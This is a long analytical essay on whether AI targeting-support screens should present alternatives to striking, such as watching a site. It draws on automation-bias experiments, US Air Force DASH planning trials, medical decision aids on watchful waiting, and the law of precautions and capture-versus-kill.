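Participants could always choose not to strike in the experiments that come nearest to a decision to kill. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) told participants that they were flying an armed drone and that mistakes could kill children. Each of 12 rounds began with eight pictures of places, each shown for about two thirds of a second and marked with an enemy or civilian symbol. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random. The participant could then change the answer before choosing whether to fire a missile or withdraw.

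| | Laboratory, 135 people | Online, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the robot's advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Changed the identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed the decision on firing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

People followed the robot even though it had said it was fallible and its advice was random. A "withdraw" button therefore does not protect against bad advice about who is in the building. But such advice need not lead to more strikes. In both experiments, people who first reported an enemy changed their minds more readily than those who first reported civilians. If the first answers had been evenly split, the robot's random objections would have prevented more strikes than they caused.

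Holbrook and colleagues designed the task to make people unsure, and say that it does not resemble how armed forces identify targets. Participants did not need military experience. They could only fire or withdraw. They could look at the last picture for as long as they liked, but it no longer showed the symbol they needed to see. The experiments therefore show how people choose between firing and withdrawing when given bad advice, but not whether they would have thought of withdrawing if the screen had offered only ways to fire.

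### Cadets and advice

*What is Human in Judgment?* gives some support to the rival view that trained officers are less easily swayed. In May 2025, 236 West Point cadets looked at the wings and tails of aircraft in pictures and judged whether each aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy's. They had seven or ten seconds for each picture. They then usually received advice, which the researchers attributed to either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public aged 25 or under who had attended university. Participants did not decide whether to shoot, so neither "strike" nor "do not strike" was an option.

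In the easier rounds, where people could check the aircraft against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI system's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, and the public in 9.0 per cent. The trials counted include those in which the advice was right. The researchers estimated rates of 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public in trials with wrong advice, after adjusting for differences such as age and skill in the practice rounds.

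Cadets also paid more attention than the public to how well tested the source was. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when told the source was extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when told it was still in testing. The description made almost no difference to how often the public changed their answers.

Training may not explain why the cadets did better, since they also knew more about AI, and the researchers had surveyed the public three years earlier. The cadets rejected correct advice from the AI system about as often as the public did, in 44.4 per cent of trials compared with 45.1 per cent. Even people who are good at rejecting bad recommendations might therefore reject software's correct recommendation to watch site A.

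The figures are much lower than those of Holbrook and colleagues, partly because the two studies count different things. The tasks also differed. People in the easier aircraft rounds could check the advice, while people in the drone task had only their memory. An officer with a few minutes to decide about a distant building may be more like the people in the drone task.

The experiment measured only errors of commission, the form of automation bias in which people follow a wrong prompt. It did not measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the software did not prompt them. The researchers acknowledge this limit, which is the most important one for a strike-only screen. Failing to send a drone because the screen did not list that option is an error of omission, so the cadets' advantage might not extend to it.

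Cadets may also be easier to influence when no answer is plainly right. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. The cadets then faced an imaginary war and chose among five ways of dividing millions of deaths between soldiers and civilians, with no option to hold off. After the adviser recommended the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians, 30 of the 62 changed their answers. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again. Robot and human advisers had about the same influence.

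Every cadet received advice, so the study cannot show how many would have changed their answers just because they were asked again. It does suggest that raising a consideration can affect cadets even after they have made a choice. A line on the screen about possible civilians might do the same, but none of the five options let cadets who had such a doubt find out more.

### Plans written by software

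In a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), the US Air Force has tested software that writes the options itself. DASH 2, in 2025, focused on "match effectors", the step of finding the best available weapon to destroy an already identified target. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or over 300 ways of attacking each target. An officer who spent ten seconds on each option would need about 50 minutes to read those for a single target.

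DASH 3, held that autumn with American, Canadian and British personnel, asked for courses of action, meaning complete plans for accomplishing a mission.

| Experiment | Who made the plans | Speed | Usable plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 2 | People alone | 3 in about 16 minutes | Similar to the software |
| DASH 2 | Software | 10 in about 8 seconds | 70% for one tool |
| DASH 3 | People alone | About 19 minutes | 48% |
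| DASH 3 | Software | Under a minute | 97% for the best tool |

The DASH 2 timings come from a general quoted in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). He added that some of the software's plans would not have worked, for subtle reasons such as a sensor that did not suit the weather. The DASH 3 figures, from Henley in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, compare the best of several tools with people in general. The people were also at a disadvantage. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the work, says in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) that the organisers deliberately gave them unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. The company with the best tool had reformatted the briefing material so that its software could read all of it.

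In DASH 2 the question was how to destroy the target, so "do not strike" could not have been a good answer. DASH 3 covered a broader range of problems, which Breaking Defense says included planning an airstrike, moving aircraft away from a damaged base, investigating an odd electromagnetic signal and protecting a drifting ship. Some of these call for plans that need not kill anyone, so software of this kind can evidently propose more than strikes. But investigating a signal is a different mission from bombing a building, not an alternative to it. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense reports how many plans were non-lethal, or whether any tool that had to plan an airstrike suggested waiting instead.

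The measure of quality has the same limit. Judges can call a plan viable if the aircraft have enough fuel and the weapon suits the target, even when leaving the target alone would be better. Ohlund gives the example of a bomber that can attack from several directions, each with its own risks and need for refuelling and surveillance. Ten such plans let a commander choose how to attack, but not whether to attack. Another step could offer that choice, since writing courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's scheme for producing a plan that units can carry out.

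The tests continued in 2026. In *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test*, Host (2026) reported quicker decisions in a related experiment in July. In *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, Edwards (2026) reported another round of DASH in September.

### Starting from a machine's ideas

One DASH 3 participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, told Henley that the software supplied "a solid starting point to build from" and that some of its plans were about 80 per cent of a solution. Such a starting point saves time, but people may stay close to an idea that someone else gives them. In the parking experiment that Gettys described, students who believed they were reading a computer's suggestions mostly added minor variations.

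In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked about 300 people to write very short stories and let some of them get ideas from a language model. Readers judged the stories written with this help more creative on average, but those stories were also more similar to each other.

This experiment involved stories, which are very different from strikes, and nobody in it had to choose between acting and waiting. The result still bears on whether an officer's colleagues will think of options missing from the screen. If the lawyer, the intelligence analyst and the drone pilot all begin with the same list of strikes, each may improve on it, but it is possible that none will suggest watching the site. Showing them the list only after they have written down their own ideas might avoid this.

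### The missing comparison

None of these experiments tests the same kind of users on the same scenario with and without non-strike options on the screen. Holbrook and colleagues studied a decision to fire, but "withdraw" was always an option. The West Point researchers studied future officers, but not a decision to use force. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez varied whether people could choose an answer outside the list, but their participants were naming objects in pictures.

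Their result and the experiments on forgotten options also suggest different effects of adding "watch A" to the list. Adding it could lead officers away from good answers on the list if it works like the vague "Other" button, but should help if it reminds them of something they would have wanted but forgot.

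## Medical decision aids that list watchful waiting

Doctors often have to present waiting as an option, because treatment can do more harm than the condition it treats. Many use a patient decision aid, which is a leaflet, video or website that states the decision, describes each option's benefits and harms, and helps people work out what matters most to them. Unlike software that ranks targets, a decision aid does not recommend an option. Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions about health* counts keeping things as they are among the options.

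Patients can go without immediate treatment in at least three ways. Under active surveillance, doctors test the patient on a schedule and aim to cure the disease if it progresses. Watchful waiting involves fewer tests, and doctors mainly treat symptoms if they appear. Doctors often suggest it to older men with prostate cancer who will probably die of something else first. A patient can also go untreated with no plan for further checks. Many people use "watchful waiting" for all three.

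A button labelled "wait" on a targeting screen would be just as vague. It could mean keeping a drone over site A with a strike ready, sending the drone elsewhere and coming back if someone fires a rocket, or dropping A from the list.

### What the standards require

The IPDAS Collaboration's *IPDAS 2005* is a checklist for decision aids that 122 researchers, health professionals, patients and policymakers from 14 countries voted on. Its criteria include whether an aid lists "the option of doing nothing" and describes how the condition would develop without treatment. Another criterion is whether the aid shows benefits and harms in equal detail, including the fonts, the order and the display of statistics. A targeting screen that showed three strikes in large type and "wait" in grey underneath would not meet this last criterion.

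A later set of 12 minimum criteria, reproduced in *Development of a decision guide to support the elderly in decision making*, kept the rule about equal detail but required only that an aid describe the available options. The current version restores inaction to the core requirements, so a tool now qualifies as a decision aid only if it lists "wait and see" wherever that is relevant. Stacey, Volk and colleagues (2025) report in *International Patient Decision Aid Standards Update (IPDAS 5.0)* that 202 voters from 26 countries took part in the revision, which Volk, Lewis and colleagues (2026) published in the *BMJ* in June.

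The new version is looser in other ways. It replaces "equal detail" with a "balanced manner", although *Balancing the presentation of information and options in patient decision aids* found little clarity about what counts as balance. The new version also treats the natural course of the condition and the probabilities of outcomes as desirable but not essential, so an aid can meet every mandatory criterion without stating how likely a patient who waits is to get worse.

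Equal detail is easier to check, and it would change what an officer sees. For 100 sites like A, under the earlier assumptions about watching, including a 20 per cent chance that a military target escapes, striking them all now would hit 95 military sites and 5 civilian ones. Watching first would hit 76 military sites, let 19 escape and spare the 5 civilian ones. A screen that showed only "95 per cent military" beside striking and "may escape" beside watching would omit the harm of striking and the benefits of watching.

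Developers of decision aids mostly follow the rule about listing inaction. Hoffmann, Beckhaus and Del Mar (2021), in *‘What happens if I do nothing?’*, examined 471 publicly available aids. They found the option in 270 and judged that only 15 of the others should have had it. Many of the rest compared options such as two ways of giving birth, where doing nothing makes no sense. Of the 270 aids that listed the option, 206 worded it as not having the test or treatment, much like a "reject" button, and 42 called it watchful waiting. Aids less often gave figures for what happens without intervention. Only 99 of the 176 that could reasonably have done so included them.

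### What decision aids change

The latest Cochrane review, *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), covers 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants and 71 decisions. All the trials compared an aid with usual care, which could be general information or nothing. People who used an aid scored about 12 points higher on 100-point knowledge tests. On 100-point scales of decisional conflict, they felt less uninformed by 10 points and less unsure of their own values by 8. They were probably more likely to choose an option that matched those values, and they regretted their decisions about as much as people given usual care.

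Decision aids have smaller and less certain effects on the choice itself. In the previous edition of the review, Stacey, Légaré and colleagues (2017) pooled 18 trials on major elective surgery and found that people with an aid were 0.86 times as likely to choose surgery. If 50 in 100 patients would have chosen it without an aid, 43 would choose it with one. The estimate was 0.79 in the 2014 edition. *Patient decision support interventions for candidates considering elective surgeries*, a later review of 58 trials by Cheng, Bansback and colleagues, found a ratio of 0.97, which is consistent with no effect. That result varied with the type of surgery, so an average effect near zero may hide real changes in some decisions.

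The evidence on screening is also uncertain. The 2017 edition found that aids made men 12% less likely to choose a PSA test, which measures a protein in the blood that tends to rise with prostate cancer. *Decision Aids for Prostate Cancer Screening Choice*, which pooled 19 trials, found no significant effect on whether men chose screening.

Decision aids can also lead people to accept more treatment. In four small trials in the 2017 edition, people with diabetes were 1.65 times as likely to start a new medicine after using one. A fuller targeting screen might also increase strikes in some situations. For example, it could show officers who tend to wait that a rocket crew usually leaves within the hour.

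None of these figures measures the effect of listing inaction alone. An aid also explains the illness, gives probabilities and asks patients about their values, and any of these could change a decision. Patients in the comparison group may also have heard about waiting from their doctor. To isolate the effect of the listing, researchers would need to compare two copies of the same aid, one without the line about waiting, but hiding a reasonable option from real patients would be hard to justify.

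### Naming one option or both

Researchers can avoid that problem by asking healthy people to imagine being ill. In *Framing options as choice or opportunity*, Abhyankar, Summers and colleagues asked 124 women at the University of Leeds to imagine that surgeons had removed an early breast cancer and that their doctor now suggested chemotherapy. They could have the standard treatment or join a trial. One group read about a choice between the two. A second read about an opportunity to take part in the trial, and a third about an opportunity to leave it, so the standard treatment was only implied for the last two groups.

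The women gave a first preference before seeing any details. Women offered a chance to join the trial had about a quarter the odds of preferring standard treatment as women who read about both options, and women offered a chance to leave had about a seventh. For example, if 40 in 100 women with a definite preference would pick standard treatment when the text names it, those ratios imply that when the text doesn't name it, 15 would pick it if offered a chance to join and 9 if offered a chance to leave. The true effect could be much smaller or larger, because each group had only about 40 women and many were undecided.

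All the women then saw information about the two options in adjacent columns and opened whichever boxes they wanted to read. Afterwards, the three groups' choices no longer differed significantly. Abhyankar and colleagues attribute this to the full, parallel information. But some women's first text had left the standard treatment implicit, and the columns named it, so the experiment can't separate the effect of learning about an option from the effect of seeing it listed.

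This study is closer to a strike-only screen than anything in the Cochrane reviews, since its wording left out an option that was available throughout. The bias disappeared easily, which is encouraging for designers, though an officer with three minutes may never reach the second column. However, the missing option was another treatment rather than inaction. The researchers did not let women refuse both treatments, on the ground that clinics seldom consider that reasonable.

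*Framing Effects on Decision-Making for Diagnostic Genetic Testing* reported a smaller effect in a larger experiment, in which 1,012 people considered a hypothetical genetic test under one of six wordings. With the plain "choice" wording, 78 per cent opted for the test, compared with 83 to 91 per cent under the others. Those included opt-in and opt-out versions and three "enhanced" choice wordings based on a theory of how attitudes, social pressure and a sense of control influence behaviour. Presenting a decision as a choice therefore does not guarantee neutrality, because the surrounding sentences also affect what people decide.

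Neither experiment found that the wording affected how satisfied people were with their decision. Armed forces that evaluate a strike list by asking officers whether they are happy with it could therefore miss this kind of bias.

The name of the waiting option may also affect whether people take it seriously, since a worried patient can at least tell from "active surveillance" that someone is doing something. In *Living with Cancer under watch and wait*, a review of interviews and similar research, some patients saw monitoring as a sensible way to preserve their quality of life, while others found it counterintuitive or even neglectful.

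The name of the condition can also change preferences. Omer, Hwang and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of Ductal Carcinoma In Situ Terminology on Patient Treatment Preferences*, gave 394 healthy women three descriptions of the same growth in the breast. When the text called it noninvasive cancer, 53 per cent preferred to avoid surgery, compared with 66 per cent for "breast lesion" and 69 per cent for "abnormal cells". This is only indirect evidence about names for waiting, because a test of "active surveillance" against "watchful waiting" would have to keep the name of the disease constant. But it raises the question of whether calling every entry on a list a "target" before anyone has decided to attack it influences that decision.

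### Waiting as a plan

For early prostate cancer, waiting can include regular testing and the option of later treatment. In ProtecT, a British trial of 1,643 men whose prostate cancer had not spread, Hamdy, Donovan and colleagues randomly assigned the men to active monitoring, surgery or radiotherapy. Men in the monitoring group had regular PSA tests, and a rise of at least 50% within a year prompted a review. The doctor and patient could then choose more tests, treatment or continued monitoring.

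*Fifteen-Year Outcomes after Monitoring, Surgery, or Radiotherapy for Prostate Cancer* (2023) reports that prostate cancer killed 3.1 per cent of the men assigned to monitoring, 2.2 per cent of those assigned to surgery and 2.9 per cent of those assigned to radiotherapy, differences small enough to be due to chance. But the cancer spread in 9.4 per cent of the monitoring group, about twice the rate in the other two. About six in ten of the men assigned to monitoring eventually had surgery or radiotherapy, and about a quarter were alive without any treatment for the cancer. A man can weigh these figures against the risk that an operation will leave him incontinent or impotent.

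A plan for site A could have the same parts:

| Part of the plan | Prostate cancer in ProtecT | Site A (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Check | PSA blood test | Drone video of the doors and yard |
| Schedule | Every 3 months for a year, then every 6 to 12 months | Continuous for 6 hours, with an hourly review |
| Trigger for review | PSA up by at least half within a year | Children appear, or men load a launcher |
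| Possible next steps | More tests, treatment or further monitoring | Drop A from the list, strike or keep watching |
| Known outcomes | Deaths and spread over 15 years | None |

The first four rows require little more than some thought beforehand. They partly address the worry that "wait" is a way to avoid deciding, because an officer who picks this plan has decided what to look for and when to look again. Someone also has to carry out the later check. If the drone leaves for another mission after an hour, the officer has in effect switched from active surveillance to no treatment, perhaps without anyone noticing.

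*The effect of watchful waiting compared to immediate test ordering instructions* describes a study in which researchers told some general practitioners to postpone blood tests for patients with unexplained complaints and told others to order them at once. Waiting proved feasible when doctors were instructed to do it, but the researchers were unsure whether doctors would wait in everyday practice, where ordering a test can make the conversation with a patient easier. A commander who wants to see results may put similar pressure on an officer to act.

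### Where the analogy weakens

Like a strike, surgery cannot be undone, but a patient under surveillance can usually have the operation later. Most of the differences between medicine and targeting make the medical evidence harder to apply to targeting software.

A patient who chooses to wait bears the risk and can refuse any option. The family that may be living at site A doesn't see the options or consent to any of them, and neither do the people a rocket crew might kill if it escapes. This makes one of the main measures of success in the Cochrane review, the match between a person's choice and their own values, less useful for judging targeting software. An officer's decision has to serve the commander's lawful objectives and protect people who have no say in it, and fitting the officer's own values isn't enough to make it good.

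Patients are also mostly new to the decisions they face, so an aid helps them partly by giving them background that a trained officer would already have for a targeting decision. Physicians are more comparable to officers, and the earlier experiments on their probability estimates and their choices between drugs suggest that what a list contains can influence experts too.

Time may not be a major obstacle in deliberate targeting. Using a decision aid during a medical consultation added only about a minute and a half on average. But many patients read the aid beforehand, and an officer in dynamic targeting may not have time to do that.

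The empty cell in the table is a more serious problem. Doctors know what usually happens to men who wait because researchers followed hundreds of them for 15 years, and early cancers are similar enough for the averages to be useful. Sites differ more, and the chance of escape depends on the terrain, the weather and who is inside. Without such data, a precise figure on the screen would make waiting look better understood than it is. It would be more honest to show a wide range or state that nobody knows.

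A tumour doesn't react to being watched, but a rocket crew may leave sooner if it hears the drone. Even if it hears nothing, the crew can leave in minutes, whereas PSA results usually come in time for a man to think about what to do. Doctors can publish their triggers for starting treatment without making the disease harder to treat, but if a crew learned that officers hold fire whenever children appear, it could bring children to the site.

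## Legal duties to consider less harmful alternatives

Attackers have a legal duty to look for ways to spare civilians, and sometimes they can comply only by waiting, looking again or calling off the attack. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets out most of the duties of this kind. No treaty requires the people who design target lists to present alternatives, although many countries require doctors who recommend an operation to tell the patient about reasonable alternatives, including no operation.

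### Whether, how and which

| Paragraph | What the attacker must do | Question it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| 57(1) | Take constant care to spare civilians in all military operations | All three |
| 57(2)(a)(i) | Do everything feasible to verify that the target is military | Whether to attack |
| 57(2)(a)(ii) | Take all feasible precautions in choosing means and methods | How |
| 57(2)(a)(iii) | Refrain if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage (proportionality) | Whether |
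| 57(2)(b) | Cancel or suspend the attack if the target proves not to be military, or the harm would be excessive | Whether |
| 57(2)(c) | Give civilians effective warning, unless circumstances do not permit | How |
| 57(3) | Among targets that offer a similar advantage, choose the one that endangers civilians least | Which |

The duty to verify is the most likely to require waiting. Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, argues that a commander who is in doubt must get more information before attacking, and that suspicion alone is never enough. An officer who doubts whether site A is military, and has a free drone and no reason to hurry, can hardly comply without first watching the site.

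Article 57 does not specify how certain an attacker must be. In *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, Schmitt and Schauss (2019) object to a single threshold of certainty. If they are right, a probability of 0.95 could justify striking a crew that is about to fire, but not a building that will still be there tomorrow.

The proportionality test does little to make planners consider alternatives, because it compares the civilian harm from a strike with the military advantage of that same strike, not with what some other action would achieve. Suppose A is certainly a rocket store, and a strike at noon would kill two neighbours who go out at 2 p.m. A lawyer might conclude that two deaths are not excessive, given the store's importance. The noon strike would then be proportionate, even though waiting two hours would save both neighbours.

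Quéguiner counts the timing of an attack as a method, so the duty to choose means and methods carefully covers this case. In the Second World War, Allied bombers hit factories in occupied countries when the workers were away. In 2003, American forces in Iraq tried to bomb urban areas at night, when the streets were empty. An attacker who can wait until two without losing the chance to hit the rocket store should therefore wait. If the software lists sites without times, someone else has to raise the option of waiting.

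Software can also suggest a bad time to strike. In 2024, *+972 Magazine* reported that Israel used the Lavender system to rate how likely residents of Gaza were to be militants. According to the report, a second system, Where's Daddy?, alerted operators when a listed man reached home, and an attack there followed. The Israeli military has disputed the magazine's account. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) uses the report as an illustration without assuming that it is accurate, and observes that attacking people at home would seem to maximise the harm to others. Such an alert leaves out the hours when the man is away from his family.

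The duty to cancel or suspend an attack applies to those who carry it out as well as those who planned it. On 14 April 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, planners began to doubt that a convoy their aircraft had been attacking was military. They paused the attacks for more than 20 minutes, sent a slower aircraft to look, and called them off when they heard that some of the vehicles were civilian. Quéguiner adds that the planners should arguably have had these doubts before the first bombs fell.

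Only Article 57(3) concerns the choice among listed strikes. If an attacker could gain a similar advantage by bombing a telephone exchange in a city or by cutting its lines in open country, the attacker must cut the lines. The rule governs only which target to attack, so it never requires the attacker to choose none of them. The screen with A, B and C would be little help even in applying this rule, because it shows how likely each site is to be military but not how many civilians live nearby or what a strike would achieve.

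A rocket crew that brings children to its site to prevent an attack breaks a separate rule against using human shields. The attacker must still take precautions to protect the children.

### What counts as feasible

Lawyers usually take "feasible" to mean practicable or practically possible, taking into account both military and humanitarian interests. Britain's first statement on the term mentioned the success of military operations, which seemed to let armies put their own interests first. According to Quéguiner, Britain added humanitarian considerations when it ratified the treaty. Algeria's declaration, as reproduced by the UN agency WIPO, refers to the circumstances, information and means available at the time.

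An idle drone is an available means even if the software doesn't list it. No army has to buy drones, but Quéguiner argues that armies must systematically use the most effective means reasonably available to them. The Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* notes that the meaning of "feasible" has changed as armies have found new ways to gather and combine information. Software that can find an idle drone in seconds could therefore strengthen an army's duty to look again, even if the army bought the software to strike faster.

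Wolf treats a precaution as feasible, and therefore required, if its benefit to civilians outweighs the military disadvantage, which could be delay, danger to troops or targets that get away. In the earlier example, watching 100 sites like A spared 5 civilian sites and let 19 military ones escape. Watching 100 sites like C would spare 20 and let 16 escape, so the legal case for watching is stronger at C. Wolf doesn't specify how many lost targets would outweigh each civilian site spared, and lawyers could reasonably disagree about A.

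Armies can also spare civilians by acting only on higher scores, but they will then miss more real targets. In a hypothetical example from Wolf, an army that acts only against people who fit a profile completely is right 99 per cent of the time but misses half of all real targets. Watching a doubtful site for longer can reduce both kinds of error if there is time.

Staff have the least time when a target appears suddenly. Quéguiner accepts that they may then make faster checks against criteria set in advance, but says they must leave room for practical precautions. He cites Human Rights Watch's report that American estimates of civilian harm in Iraq in 2003 usually worked well for planned targets and less well for sudden ones.

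### States outside the Protocol

According to Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, 175 states have ratified the treaty. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey did not sign. These states must still follow customary law, which is what states generally do because they believe the law requires it. A Red Cross study of customary law includes all the main duties in Article 57. Wolf thinks the duty to verify is likely custom in civil wars as well as in wars between states.

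The US Department of Defense updated its law of war manual in 2023 to describe a duty to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. The update also added a section on feasible precautions to verify targets. But the department does not accept Article 57(3) as customary law, and some scholars say the department is wrong. States therefore agree more widely that an attacker must check what a target is than that an attacker must choose the target whose attack would endanger civilians least.

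### Capturing instead of killing

Identity checks do not protect a correctly identified fighter. Lawyers disagree about whether soldiers may kill a fighter they could safely capture.

*Direct Participation in Hostilities*, the International Committee of the Red Cross's guidance on civilians who join in fighting, holds in section IX that force against a lawful target must not exceed what is actually necessary to accomplish a legitimate military purpose in the circumstances. Troops need not run extra risks, or expose civilians to them, to take someone alive. But killing a person when there is plainly no need for lethal force would "defy basic notions of humanity". One of its examples is an unarmed civilian in a restaurant who is passing targeting information to an air force by phone. If the air force's enemy firmly controls the area, its soldiers may be able to arrest the civilian.

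The guidance draws on the jurist Jean Pictet, who wrote that soldiers should capture an enemy if they can, wound if they can't capture, and kill only if neither would work. Most of the experts the committee consulted thought this approach was unlikely to work in large battles. At one of their meetings, the experts debated whether section IX stated existing law (ICRC, 2008). The guidance itself, also published in the committee's journal as the ICRC's *Interpretive Guidance* (2008), recommends how to interpret the law and does not claim to change it.

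In *The Power to Kill or Capture Enemy Combatants*, Goodman (2013) argues that states had agreed to important restraints on killing enemy combatants. His rule is narrow, and his example in a Lawfare post is a case where capture would be as effective as killing and would pose no risk to the attacker's forces.

W. Hays Parks, a former Pentagon lawyer who had taken part in the Red Cross meetings, argued in 2010 that the committee had no mandate or expertise to write section IX and had got the law wrong. Corn, Blank and colleagues (2013) argue in *Belligerent Targeting and the Invalidity of a Least Harmful Means Rule* that the law permits lethal force as a first resort against anyone an attacker has identified as an enemy fighter, until wounds, capture or surrender put the fighter out of action. In *Corn, Blank, Jenks, and Jensen Respond to Goodman on Capture-Instead-of-Kill*, they accuse Goodman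 of confusing law with policy. On their view, a government may tell its troops to prefer capture without having a legal duty to do so.

Parks and Corn's group have the stronger case on what armies currently accept as law, since the US manual adopts their position and the Red Cross presents its view only as a recommendation. But the two sides disagree about relatively few situations. Even Goodman's rule would seldom apply in dynamic targeting, where the attacker is often an aircraft crew with no troops nearby. The officer in the running example has no authority over the ground troops who could detain the people at A, and sending them might be dangerous. The dispute also does not affect the duty to watch A, which arises because nobody is yet sure who is inside.

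In its 2006 judgment on the army's targeted killings, Israel's Supreme Court went further than Corn and colleagues would. The court treated members of Palestinian armed groups as civilians who lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities. It held that even then the army must not attack them if "a less harmful means can be employed", such as arrest and trial. The army need not attempt an arrest that would put soldiers' lives at too great a risk. Goodman, in *What Obama won't say about drones*, presents the judgment as a statement of modern international law. That is a generous reading, because the court relied partly on a principle of Israeli domestic law, and its rule covers people it classed as civilians, not regular soldiers.

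### Lethal force as a last resort

Outside armed conflict, human rights law governs killing by the state and requires officials to consider alternatives before they use lethal force. The leading European case is *McCann v United Kingdom* (1995). British soldiers in Gibraltar shot dead three members of the Irish Republican Army who they believed were about to set off a car bomb by remote control. The three were unarmed and there was no bomb in their car.

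The European Convention on Human Rights allows lethal force only when it is absolutely necessary, for purposes such as defending people from violence. The European Court of Human Rights found, by ten votes to nine, that Britain had broken this rule. The majority faulted the planning of the operation and did not blame the soldiers, who honestly believed what their superiors had told them. The authorities could have stopped the suspects at the border, and they had not allowed enough for the chance that their intelligence was wrong. They had also passed on a series of guesses to the soldiers as facts, which made shooting almost unavoidable.

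This reasoning fits a strike-only screen better than anything in Article 57 does, because the court recognised that people who control what others know can settle a decision before anyone pulls a trigger. But the court was applying the law on police operations, and a military officer in an ordinary war would not have to show that every strike was absolutely necessary.

US strikes on boats that the government says were carrying drugs show how much depends on which law applies. The strikes began in the Caribbean in September 2025, later spread to the eastern Pacific, and had killed more than 100 people by the end of that year. The US Coast Guard had long dealt with such boats by firing warning shots, disabling their engines and arresting their crews, so nobody needed software to remind them of that option. After the first strike, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that the president had chosen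 to blow up the boat instead of intercepting it.

| Legal view of the strikes | When the US may kill the crew | Must it consider interception? |
|---|---|---|
| There is an armed conflict and the crew are enemy fighters | Until they surrender, are captured or are otherwise out of action | Not according to Corn and colleagues; Goodman's rule would require capture if it was as effective and carried no risk |
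| There is an armed conflict but the crew are civilians | Only while they take a direct part in hostilities | If they take no part, the US may not attack them at all |
| There is no armed conflict | Only as a last resort against a threat to life | Yes |

The Trump administration takes the first view and told Congress that the country was in an armed conflict with drug cartels. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, took the third in October 2025 and called for the strikes to stop. Türk's view is more persuasive, because smuggling drugs is a crime and not an armed attack, however many people the drugs kill. The United States also says that the main human rights treaty does not bind it outside its territory, but most lawyers regard the ban on arbitrary killing as customary international law.

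Interception was at least sometimes practicable. In October 2025 the US Navy picked up two survivors of a strike on a partly submerged vessel, and the government sent them home to Colombia and Ecuador.

### American policy on capture

A government's policy can require officials to consider alternatives to a strike even where the law of armed conflict may not. In May 2013 President Obama issued guidance that made capture the preferred option in operations against terrorism suspects outside the United States and areas of active hostilities. Before a lethal strike, officials had to conclude that capture was not feasible and that no other reasonable alternative would deal with the threat. They also needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be hurt.

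These rules made officials address non-strike options explicitly, but strikes continued to far outnumber captures. Officials could consider an arrest in Yemen or Somalia every time and still reject it because the local government was too weak to help and a raid was dangerous.

President Trump replaced the guidance in 2017 with looser rules that no longer required the target to pose an imminent threat to Americans and let commanders approve more strikes themselves. President Biden tightened them again in 2022, restoring presidential approval for most targets and a preference for capture. In February 2025 CBS News reported that the second Trump administration had lifted Biden's limits and given commanders wider authority. The administration has not published its full rules, so outsiders cannot tell whether commanders must still rule out capture before striking.

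### Relying on a display with no alternatives

Article 57 addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Software has no legal duties, and the article does not require a display to list anything. An officer who selects site A from a strike-only display, sends a drone to check it and consults a lawyer may have complied fully. The Israeli military responded similarly to the reports about Lavender, arguing that critics should look at the whole targeting process and not only the software.

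A commander may also rely on information from others. Quéguiner says that planners do not need personal knowledge of a target, but remain responsible if they make a wrong decision through incompetence, negligence or bad faith, even when the intelligence was reliable. By that standard, an officer may use a well-tested score as evidence that A is military, but not as evidence that longer observation was impossible. If the officer knew that a drone was free, its absence from the options on the screen is a poor excuse for overlooking it.

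An officer who had three minutes and never thought of using the drone to look again is a harder case. The law judges people by what was practicable with the information they had, and it excuses honest mistakes but not careless ones. A tribunal might find that any competent officer would have thought of it. But the experiments on forgotten options suggest that capable people often overlook options they would recognise at once if shown them, and telling them they have a duty to consider alternatives does not remind them at the right moment.

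*Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) accepts that humans are responsible for complying with the law, but argues that treating this software as a mere tool underestimates its effect on their decisions. *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (Dorsey and Bo, 2025) warns that the software could restrict or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions. The second paper relies on a case study of Israel's reported practice, which makes the concern credible but cannot show how often a missing option changed what an officer did.

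If the duty binds people, it can also bind those who choose the software. Wolf argues that armies must take feasible precautions at every stage of using such a system, including deciding whether to use software at all, choosing the features by which it recognises targets, and giving its operators extra checks. Under the reported Lavender procedure, the only check was whether the proposed target was a man. Any further check that would catch mistakes is a possible precaution, and Wolf would require it if the benefit to civilians outweighed the military disadvantage.

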